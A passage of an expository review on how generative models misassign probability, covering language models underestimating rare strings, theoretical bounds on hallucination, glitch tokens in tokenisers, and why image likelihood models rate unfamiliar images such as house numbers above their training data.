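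One study drew a million strings from a distribution P and trained new models on them, including GPT-2 networks and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. It then drew another 500,000 strings from P and computed log Q(x) − log P(x) for each, where Q is the trained model's distribution. The models gave most of these strings too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer strings.

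Part of this result was inevitable. The average of log P(x) − log Q(x) over strings drawn from P is the model's log loss minus the lowest possible log loss, so it can't be negative. Any imperfect model therefore underestimates the log probability of such strings on average. The informative part is that the shortfall grew with rarity and that the models did not make up for it by overestimating the common strings.

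The models' perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, gives a rough minimum for the shortfall. The medium GPT-2 had a perplexity of 25.4 after training on a million strings and 21.6 after training on 30 million. The difference in log loss is about 0.16 per token, or 3.2 for a string of 20 tokens. The first model must have underestimated the probability of a typical string of that length by a factor of at least about 25.

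More data helped at first, but for most of the distribution the improvement levelled off well before 30 million strings. A larger GPT-2 did only slightly better, with a perplexity of 21.3, and the LSTM did much worse, with 35.0. After about five passes through the original million strings, the medium GPT-2 assigned its training strings, including the rare ones, almost exactly their true probabilities, but it still underestimated the probabilities of the test strings.

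To find the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test string, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. This produced 15 million strings, most of them ill-formed. The estimated probabilities were about right after a few edits but too high after more. They were also too high for strings of randomly chosen tokens. The models had shifted probability from rare but sensible strings to nonsense, which is the error that log loss penalises least.

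The problem was worse when the language was more predictable. LeBrun and colleagues made four versions of the language, ranging from one that concentrates its probability on fewer strings to one that spreads it widely, and the models' estimates were most accurate on the versions that spread it widely. This fits their interpretation that such models spread probability too evenly. The errors also grew faster with length than the average error per token would predict, so length alone doesn't explain them.

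These models are small and old by current standards. Larger models trained on more data have a lower log loss, and the average shortfall must shrink by the same amount because it equals the excess loss. But the average doesn't show whether the remaining errors still fall mainly on rare sentences. The artificial language is also probably less structured than English. On the other hand, a GPT-2 network should be unusually good at imitating another GPT-2 network, so the experiment may have understated the difficulty of learning a real language.

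### From unseen facts to false statements

A model can also put probability on sentences that are well formed and plausible but false, which researchers call hallucinations. These are harder to notice than nonsense. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that gives every string a positive probability will sometimes state a falsehood, and they set out to prove how often this happens.

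Arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, cannot be worked out from other facts. Suppose the training text contains 100 million true statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of these statements concern people whose birthday is stated only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody whose birthday is not in the training text.

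A model that imitates this source must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It has no evidence about their birthdays, so it can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its rate of false statements is then 19.9%. The number of people mentioned once indicates how many people are missing. The model may still get the birthdays of those mentioned once right, since it may have memorised them.

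The argument requires the model to be calibrated, which is a weaker condition than matching P exactly. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives any particular probability have that same probability, on average, under P. A model that splits the probability for an unseen person equally among the 365 dates can be calibrated, although P puts all of it on one date. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with high probability, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the miscalibration and two other terms. One term is small when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and the other is small when the training set is large.

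### Writing true statements and recognising them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to question answering and other kinds of error. It relates generating valid statements to telling valid statements from invalid ones. In the classification test, half the statements are valid ones drawn from P, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random from E, the set of plausible errors. Any language model can be used as the classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model's distribution Q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E.

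If the model sorts a fraction s of the statements wrongly, then it generates errors at a rate of at least

2s − |V|/|E| − δ.

In this version, the miscalibration δ is the difference between the total probabilities that Q and P give to the statements above the threshold.

The proof covers two kinds of misclassification. First, a fraction f of the errors may lie above the threshold. Each has a probability above 1/|E| under Q, so the model generates them at a total rate of at least f. Second, valid statements with a total probability v under P may lie below the threshold. If δ is zero, Q also puts a total probability of v below the threshold. Each valid statement there gets at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must be errors. The test is half valid statements and half errors, so f + v equals 2s. Adding the error rates above and below the threshold gives the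 bound.

In the birthday example, the model gives each date for an unseen person a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies all of that person's dates as invalid, including the correct one. Unseen people make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate s is 10% and 2s is 20%, which agrees with the direct argument.

For a finite sample, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

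r − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and r is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N. With r at 20%, N at 100 million and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18.0%. With a million examples it is only 7.7%, and with 10,000 it is below zero and guarantees nothing. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so for very large N the singleton rate is close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve.

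The singleton rate, r, is the share of statements, not of people, that appear only once. If the text gives 200 people's birthdays once each and another 800 people's birthdays ten times each, a fifth of the people are singletons, but r is 200/8,200, or 2.4%. The informal version of the result, that a model will be wrong about 20% of birthdays if 20% of them appear once, is easy to misread as referring to 20% of people.

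The bound also doesn't account for every kind of hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, but Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem doesn't make these errors inevitable, because most publications are mentioned many times. Nor does it apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and colleagues attribute some other errors to models that are poorly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and got the right answer.

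### Calibration and "I don't know"

A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" about every unseen person. But people who write about a birthday usually give the date, so the training text rarely contains "I don't know". In the example, a model that always gave this answer for unseen people would have a miscalibration δ of 20%, and the lower bound would fall to zero.

Log loss discourages this during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of 5.9 on each unseen birthday, but ruling out all the dates gives an infinite loss. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that if δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss, so ordinary training tends to make δ small. Cutting off the low-probability tail when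 sampling doesn't help with the birthdays, because all the dates are equally likely.

Later training that changes the model's behaviour can also worsen its calibration. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which both papers reproduce, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. For example, a program could avoid hallucinating by answering only what it can with a table of answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

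They blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improves the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and guessing a birthday loses almost 9 points on average. The −4 in the experiment by Kang and colleagues corresponds to a threshold of 80%. Scoring this way gives developers a reason to train models to abstain, but a model benefits only if it has a good estimate of its own chance of being right.

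### The innovation rate

The most debatable assumption in the 2024 argument is that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but it is wrong for much of what people want from a language model, because patterns in the training text often make some new statements far more likely to be true than others.

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) keeps this assumption but drops calibration. It defines the innovation rate as the total probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Unlike the missing mass, this rate depends only on the model and the training data, so a developer can estimate it by generating statements and checking what fraction are new.

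Suppose at most 1,000 statements are true and a million statements are unseen. Each unseen statement then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, so on average at most 0.1% of the model's innovation is true. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, the chance that 10% or more of it is true is at most 1%. With 99% probability, then, a model with an innovation rate of 20% makes false statements at a rate of at least 18%. The general bound is

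hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (δ|U|)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here K is the largest possible number of true statements, |U| is the number of unseen ones, and δ is now the chance that the bound fails.

A model could avoid these errors by being badly calibrated, but only if that reduced how often it makes new statements (its innovation rate). The bound doesn't weaken as the training set grows, whereas one version of the earlier bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough. More data can still help by lowering the innovation rate. Das and Srivastava lose a factor of K + 1 when they translate their result back into missing mass. With 1,000 possible facts, a missing mass of 20% guarantees only that a calibrated model's innovation rate is at least 0.02%.

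Equating innovation with hallucination depends on a definition of truth that allows little generalisation. In this framework, a statement is true if P can produce it, and nothing in the training data helps to distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. This assumption fails for the wildlife station's form in an earlier section, because a model that worked out the form's three menus from a few sentences could write all the other sentences correctly, and all of its innovation would be valid.

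Das and Srivastava tested how well the link holds when their assumptions fail. They trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then had people and four language models judge whether the generated texts could be reviews. The rejection rate closely followed the innovation rate. But n-gram models trained on so little data often produce garbled text when they depart from their sources, so this is weak evidence about modern models, and the paper leaves open whether the link holds for them. It also suggests that feedback could break the link, because further training can favour true new statements if something outside the model checks them.

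### Tokens that training left out

The theorems above concern whole statements, but a single token can also be unfamiliar. Developers usually build the vocabulary first, with byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a collection of text, so that common words and word parts become single tokens. Developers then train the model, often on a different or more carefully filtered collection. A string that is frequent in the first collection and nearly absent from the second gets a token that hardly ever appears in training.

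Such entries are called glitch tokens, and the most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the vocabularies of many models for them. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokeniser, has many more glitch tokens than GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser was trained on the same data as the model. But a tokeniser trained on the model's own data can still contain glitch tokens, because one repetitive document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced some tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming, to single documents.

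A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which usually starts with small random values. If a token never appears in training, gradient descent does not change its embedding, just as it did not change the unused unit in the network fitted to x². The embedding stays near its starting values unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero. But the token is still a possible output in every softmax, and because it is never the right answer, each training step lowers its score a little. The token therefore carries almost no information when a user types it, and the model almost never produces it.

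*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models by asking them to repeat tokens, spell them and count their characters. GPT-3.5 repeated " davidjl" as "justice". When a user asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome and left out a space, the tokeniser produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry. In the repetition task, the most common failure in every model was a string of random characters, which accounted for 30% of failures in the smaller Llama 2 model and 80% in GPT-3.5. Models produced these strings when given tokens made up of punctuation and other symbols. In other cases they misspelled the token, substituted an unrelated word or repeated the question.

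Recent models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and tests the entire vocabularies of ten open models. Estimates of how common these tokens are differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mainly because the tests differ.

| Study | What counts as a glitch token | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | too little training, judged from the model's weights | 0.1–1% |
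| Li and colleagues | any failure to repeat, spell or count characters | 4% |
| Tang and colleagues | failure to repeat the token exactly | 7–10% |
| Tang and colleagues | any failure to repeat, spell or count characters | 12–20% |

The broader tests almost certainly include many well-trained tokens. A model receives a word as one or a few tokens, not as letters, so it can use the word correctly and still miscount its letters. Li and colleagues count GPT-3.5's misspelling of "hierarchy" as a failure. They also found that their glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three public collections of instructions and conversations. Tokens that common are unlikely to have been missing from training. For the narrower problem of inputs that training left out, the lowest estimate is probably the most relevant.

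Developers can find likely glitch tokens without running the whole vocabulary through a model. Land and Bartolo look for tokens whose embeddings barely changed during training, then check them by prompting the model. Glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so Li and colleagues search the clusters where they have already found some. Their method needs about 73% fewer queries than testing every token, but it finds only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

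Glitch tokens are harder to repair. One remedy is to delete the merge that creates the token, so that the model receives its text in smaller, familiar pieces. When Tang and colleagues tried this on two models, it fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, and the total number of faulty tokens rose. The tokeniser builds longer tokens out of shorter ones, so deleting the merge for "rastructure" also prevented it from forming "Infrastructure".

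One method for fixing glitch tokens leaves the tokeniser unchanged. For each glitch token, it tests other tokens that spell the same text and substitutes the replacement that works best. It fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average, compared with 71% for the best of three methods that alter the model's internals. It doesn't replace normal tokens, so it can't break them. The method also reduced the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests containing glitch tokens from 23.4% to 6.1%.

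This repair changes only how the text "fortawesome" is divided into tokens. One model described a game about building forts when given the text as a single token, and the icon library of that name when given it in familiar pieces. Whether an input is familiar to a model can therefore depend on how the software encodes it as well as on what the user wrote. The repair is not possible for 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, which are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can replace.

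## Why image models rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones

Many generative models can compute a likelihood for any image, meaning the probability or density that the learned distribution Q gives it. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed catching unfamiliar inputs by fitting a model to the training images and refusing any image whose likelihood is low. This method often fails because some unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods than the training images.

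### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed likelihoods for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

Three kinds of model all gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs. PixelCNN predicts pixel values one after another, as a language model predicts tokens. Glow is a normalising flow, which reversibly converts an image into a list of numbers and calculates the image's density from the density of those numbers. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, and its likelihoods are approximate.

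Researchers usually report an image's likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the base-2 log loss divided by the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN). A lower figure means a higher likelihood, and a model that assigns equal probability to all 256 levels of every value scores 8.

| Glow trained on | Training images | Withheld images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
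| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A gap of 1.075 bits per dimension, over 3,072 dimensions, comes to about 3,300 bits per image. By this measure, a typical image of a house number has about 10^994 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

Glow also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than its own training data when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, or on ImageNet. The ImageNet model gave CIFAR-10 images slightly higher likelihoods too. But a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers.

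Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images throughout training. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Yet samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers.

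### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

A region can have high density and still have a negligible chance of being sampled. Suppose we draw 3,072 numbers independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. At a distance r from the origin, the log density is a constant minus r²/2, so it is highest at the origin. But r² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 3,072, and nearly every sample lies at a distance between 53 and 58. The log density there is about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower than at the origin.

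Samples rarely fall near the origin because there is so little volume there. Suppose two equally thin shells have radii of 55.4 and half that. The density in the inner shell is e^1,152 times higher, but its volume is 2^3,071, or about e^2,129, times smaller. A sample is therefore about 10^424 times less likely to fall in the inner shell than in the outer one. Similarly, all sixes was the most likely single sequence from the loaded die, but it was still rare.

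Gaussian models can also reproduce the reversal and its asymmetry, even when each fits its own data perfectly. Suppose the familiar data come from a standard Gaussian and the unfamiliar data from one with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.8. The unfamiliar samples lie about 44 from the centre, so the standard Gaussian gives them a log density 553 nats higher than it gives its own samples. If we swap the two, the narrower Gaussian gives the wider one's samples a log density 864 nats lower than it gives its own.

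Nalisnick and colleagues think something similar happens with images, because house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. They approximated the log density with a quadratic around the average image. For a simplified version of Glow, this predicts that house numbers will get the higher likelihood whatever the network's weights are. It also predicts that moving every pixel towards mid-grey will raise an image's likelihood, which happened for both collections. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted that a model trained on ImageNet, the most varied collection, would assign higher likelihoods to the others.

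### The typical-set account

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a general explanation. In high dimensions, nearly all of a distribution's probability lies in its typical set, where the log density is close to its average. Images of house numbers could lie outside that set, in a region with high density but too little volume to hold much probability. Detection would then fail because Bishop's rule treats only low likelihoods as suspicious, even if the model's high likelihoods were correct.

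The remedy is to treat likelihoods that are too high as suspicious too. For a batch of M images, the typicality test computes

| (1/M) Σ −log Q(x) − H |,

where the sum is over the batch and H is the average of −log Q(x) over the training images. It flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using withheld familiar images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches.

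Batches help because averages vary less than single values, but someone screening inputs usually has to judge each image separately. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, tried a two-sided test on single images. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 on house numbers, and the two-sided test raised this to 0.845. On celebrity faces, however, the two-sided test did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.458.

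The test fails when unfamiliar images have about the same likelihoods as familiar ones. A PixelCNN trained on clothing assigned images of letters about the same likelihoods as clothing, so the test flagged only 1% of the letters, even in batches of 25. With Glow trained on faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to the training average than those of withheld faces, so no threshold could catch the photographs without also flagging the faces.

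### If house numbers have zero density under P

The typical-set account holds only if house numbers have positive density under P. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) find this implausible in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They would not expect the process behind CIFAR-10 to produce a house number even in infinitely many draws. If the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions have disjoint supports, the true density of house numbers under P is zero, and any density the model assigns to them is an error. They acknowledge that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint.

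They also point out two awkward consequences of the alternative, in which the supports overlap. No method could then separate the two kinds of image perfectly, even with exact knowledge of P, and a wrong model could detect unfamiliar images better than a perfect one. They demonstrated the second consequence by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. On celebrity faces, the true distribution had an AUROC of 0.96 and the imperfect copy 0.98. This result is surprising but not contradictory, because a good description of P contains no information about which unfamiliar images will turn up.

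Another objection is that the typical set's boundary is arbitrary. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and we toss it 100 times. The typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads, so it excludes the most probable sequence, 100 heads. But if we replaced one of the typical sequences with 100 heads, the new set would be the same size and slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't justify excluding 100 heads. As with the twelve sixes, we have reason to be suspicious of that sequence only if some other process would produce it more often.

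Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to estimation error and show that the error can be tiny on average. Suppose P is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of its probability to 100 images that P can't produce. Each impossible image then has a probability of 0.0001, about 100 times that of a real one. The log loss on real images rises by only 0.01, and 99% of the model's samples are still real. If the unfamiliar images occupy a much smaller share of the space, the model can rate them as more likely while almost never generating one. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to correct the error.

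Some of the disagreement is about which distribution the claim applies to. The 2019 paper discussed the typical set of the model, Q, and later papers applied the idea to P. The claim is hardly in doubt for Q, because the model gives house numbers a high density but doesn't generate them. The dispute is about whether that high density is correct.

The success of typicality tests doesn't show whether the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images are correct, because a test for abnormally high likelihoods will catch these images even if the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative experiment. They trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to give unfamiliar images low likelihoods as well as fitting the familiar ones, and the familiar images kept their high likelihoods. The architecture can therefore represent a model without this reversal, but ordinary training doesn't produce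 one.

### Entropy and compressed size

House numbers may also get high likelihoods simply because they are easy to predict. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, make this precise by splitting a model's average log loss on images from D into two parts:

average of −log Q(x) = H(D) + KL(D‖Q).

The entropy H(D) is the lowest average loss that any model could achieve on D. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(D‖Q), is the extra loss from using Q instead of D. Only the divergence measures how badly the model fits the images, but the likelihood depends on both.

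The results of the 2018 study show how this can produce the reversal. A Glow model trained on house numbers gets 2.057 bits per dimension on them, so their entropy is probably no higher than that. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gets 2.389 on the same images. The extra 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image, comes from training on different data. But the CIFAR-10 model's loss on CIFAR-10 photographs is 3.464. The house numbers are so much easier to predict that it still rates them as more likely.

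This explanation doesn't require the model to be wrong if the supports overlap. If they are disjoint and the model is perfect, KL(D‖Q) and the loss on house numbers are both infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that nobody observes an infinite loss, and accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

Entropy describes a whole distribution, so Serrà and colleagues used a related measure for single images, the size in bits of each image after lossless compression. Images with smaller compressed files tended to receive higher likelihoods. Across 12 image collections, the correlation between file size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and around −0.77 for models trained on images of clothing. File size alone detected images of house numbers about as badly as the likelihood did, with an AUROC of 0.077.

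They also changed complexity directly by averaging the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily, although none of these images resembled anything in CIFAR-10.

Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x) from the log loss, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ Q(x) − L(x).

A high S means that the model predicts the image badly compared with a general-purpose compressor. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using S raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 and on celebrity faces from 0.621 to 0.863. S worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes. The AUROC there was 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. The results also depend on the compressor, as the AUROC on house numbers was only 0.787 with the older PNG format instead of the newer FLIF.

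### Comparing two models

The corrected score is a likelihood ratio in disguise. A compressor that stores an image in b bits in effect gives it a probability of 2^−b, so S compares the trained model Q with a reference model R. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why such comparisons help. When we subtract the average log likelihoods of the two models on the same images, the entropy cancels:

average of log Q(x) − log R(x) = KL(D‖R) − KL(D‖Q).

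If R were the Glow model trained on house numbers, the comparison would favour R by about 1,000 bits for an average house number. But a developer rarely knows which unfamiliar images to expect, so R has to be a substitute. It can be a compressor, a model of millions of unrelated images, or a model trained on randomly altered training images. Ren and colleagues proposed the third option in 2019, and Serrà and colleagues quote its AUROC as 0.912 for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

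*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik) argues that the likelihood ratio is a principled method, not just a patch for a broken one. Plain likelihood can be seen as a ratio whose denominator, R, gives every image the same density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that plain likelihood is the optimal detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly. This fits the results of Serrà and colleagues, who detected uniform random noise perfectly using plain likelihood. Images of house numbers are nothing like uniform noise, so there is no reason to expect plain likelihood to work for them.

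### Dependence on coordinates

An image's probability density depends on how we measure the data. Suppose a camera's photographs have brightnesses spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere. If the software stores the square of the brightness instead, the density of the stored value is 1/(2x), where x is the original brightness. Photographs with brightness 0.1 now have a density of 5, and those with brightness 0.9 have a density of 0.56. The photographs and their probabilities haven't changed, but a detector that flags low density would now be more likely to flag the bright ones.

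Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that, as long as the density is positive, a reversible change of coordinates can change how points rank by density, even for a perfect model. Which images a model rates as more likely should therefore depend on how the images are represented. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

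Zhang and colleagues reply that changing coordinates cannot make the density positive at a point where the true density is zero. If images of house numbers lie outside the support of P, a perfect model would still rank them last.

Coordinates probably don't explain why the models rated house numbers as more likely, because the reversal appeared in PixelCNN as well as in Glow. PixelCNN gives probabilities to discrete pixel values, and reversibly relabelling discrete outcomes doesn't change their probabilities. The coordinate argument is still a good reason not to treat density alone as a measure of familiarity.

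### Local patterns, clusters and thin regions

If the model is in error, one possible cause of its overrating simple images is its convolutional architecture, which processes images through small local patches. Kirichenko et al. (2020) and Schirrmeister et al. (2020) found that flows rely heavily on relationships between neighbouring pixels. Pixels in smooth areas are easy to predict from their neighbours in any photograph, so a model that has learned this from photographs of animals will also give high likelihoods to the smooth background of a house number. Schirrmeister et al. replaced Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones, which improved detection of unfamiliar images but made the likelihoods of familiar images worse.

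Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point to the single Gaussian from which flows and variational autoencoders usually start. Real image collections often form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. A continuous reversible map can't split one Gaussian into separate clusters, so some probability density remains between them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, a flow gave points between the clusters an average log likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 for real data. Starting from two Gaussians lowered the average for the points in between to −40.11.

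The same change helped with images, nearly doubling the loss on handwritten digits, from 1,372 to 2,680, for Glow trained on trousers and sneakers. But models trained on only trousers or only sneakers, with a single Gaussian, still had losses of just 1,792 and 1,595. Those models had no second cluster to separate, so a bridge between clusters can't be the whole explanation.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a region can have a high density but contain little probability, because its volume is small. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they occupy a region with fewer dimensions. Suppose a model spreads nearly all its probability over a disc about 1 unit wide and 10⁻⁷ thick, and puts one millionth of it on a needle about 1 unit long and 10⁻⁷ thick. The needle has about a ten-millionth of the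 disc's volume, so its density is about ten times higher, yet only one sample in a million comes from it. This also explains why a model trained on simple images doesn't rate complex ones as more likely. Complex images occupy a much larger region, and the model would often generate them if it gave that region a high density.

They therefore flag an image as unfamiliar if its likelihood is low, or if the model's density around it extends in unusually few directions. They tested this on flows and diffusion models. The table shows AUROC, with the training collection first in each column.

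| Model and score | CIFAR-10, then SVHN | CIFAR-10, then CelebA | SVHN, then CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Flow, complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Flow, likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Flow, likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion, likelihood and dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

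The reversal is as strong in the diffusion model as in the flow. The table also shows that the earlier remedies can worsen detection on easy pairs, which researchers had often missed by testing only the difficult ones. When a model trained on house numbers had to detect CIFAR-10 photographs, the complexity correction reduced the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771 and the likelihood ratio reduced it to 0.302. The likelihood ratio also did far worse on house numbers than the 0.912 quoted earlier. Ren and colleagues had used PixelCNN and Kamkari and colleagues used a flow, so the method's performance probably depends a lot on the model.

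Kamkari and colleagues reject the view that poor fit causes the reversal, because their models give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than even the models' own samples. This comparison involves only the model's distribution Q, so it can't show that Q matches the true distribution P. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also assume that the true density is about zero on the unfamiliar images. The two accounts are therefore more similar than they sound, since both allow the model to be accurate nearly everywhere and wrong in a region of tiny volume.

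### Rankings learned from a single image

More recent work suggests that the ranking depends little on the training data. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of network. The rankings from PixelCNN++ and a diffusion model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Smooth, easily compressed images came first in both. The PixelCNN++ ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with simplicity, measured by JPEG file size.

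They then retrained two models, Glow and iGPT, which predicts pixels with a language-model architecture, on the single training photograph to which the original models had given the lowest density. The new rankings of the test images correlated with the original rankings at 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT. So a model fitted to one complicated photograph still gave higher densities to simple images it had never seen.

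This is strong evidence that much of the ranking comes from the networks and their training, so agreement among many different models is weaker evidence that house numbers have a high density under P. It doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, since a perfect model might also favour simple images. One exception is DINOv2, which was trained to produce useful features rather than to generate images. Its ranking was almost unrelated to those of PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model, which Lu and colleagues attribute to CIFAR-10's low resolution.

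They also found that a complexity correction based on JPEG barely changed the ranking, which still had a correlation of 0.96 with simplicity. Serrà and colleagues require lossless compression, and ordinary JPEG is lossy, so this result may understate how well their own correction works. Still, it shows that a correction can improve detection between two collections without removing the preference for simple images within one.

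### Images without a narrow typical set

The intuition behind the typical-set account comes from distributions whose samples all have similar log densities. For a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the log densities of 50,000 samples would span only about 400 nats. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, tested whether photographs behave the same way. They trained a network to estimate log densities for greyscale ImageNet pictures with 4,096 pixels and applied it to 50,000 test images. The highest density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest, a span of about 32,000 nats. Pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and detailed textures had the lowest.

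Both kinds of image appear in the same collection, so the textures must occupy a vastly larger volume to make up for their low density. This supports the idea that density and volume trade off, as in the Gaussian and in the account of Kamkari and colleagues. But it undermines the idea that familiar images share a narrow band of log densities and unfamiliar images fall outside it. A typicality test has to accept nearly the whole range of familiar likelihoods, so it can also accept many unfamiliar images.

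These log densities are also estimates. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images and found that both gave nearly the same log density to each image. They point out that the estimates therefore depend little on the particular sample, though both networks could still share an error. The single-image experiments by Lu and colleagues make it more plausible that the networks share a preference for simple images.

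The reversal also occurs in newer kinds of model. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports it for rectified flows, which generate images by moving noise towards data along nearly straight paths. Typicality is still a popular explanation and remedy for the reversal. *LACToS* (2026), which presents a method for finding anomalies within images, describes typicality as more effective than likelihood for detecting unfamiliar images, especially in high dimensions.

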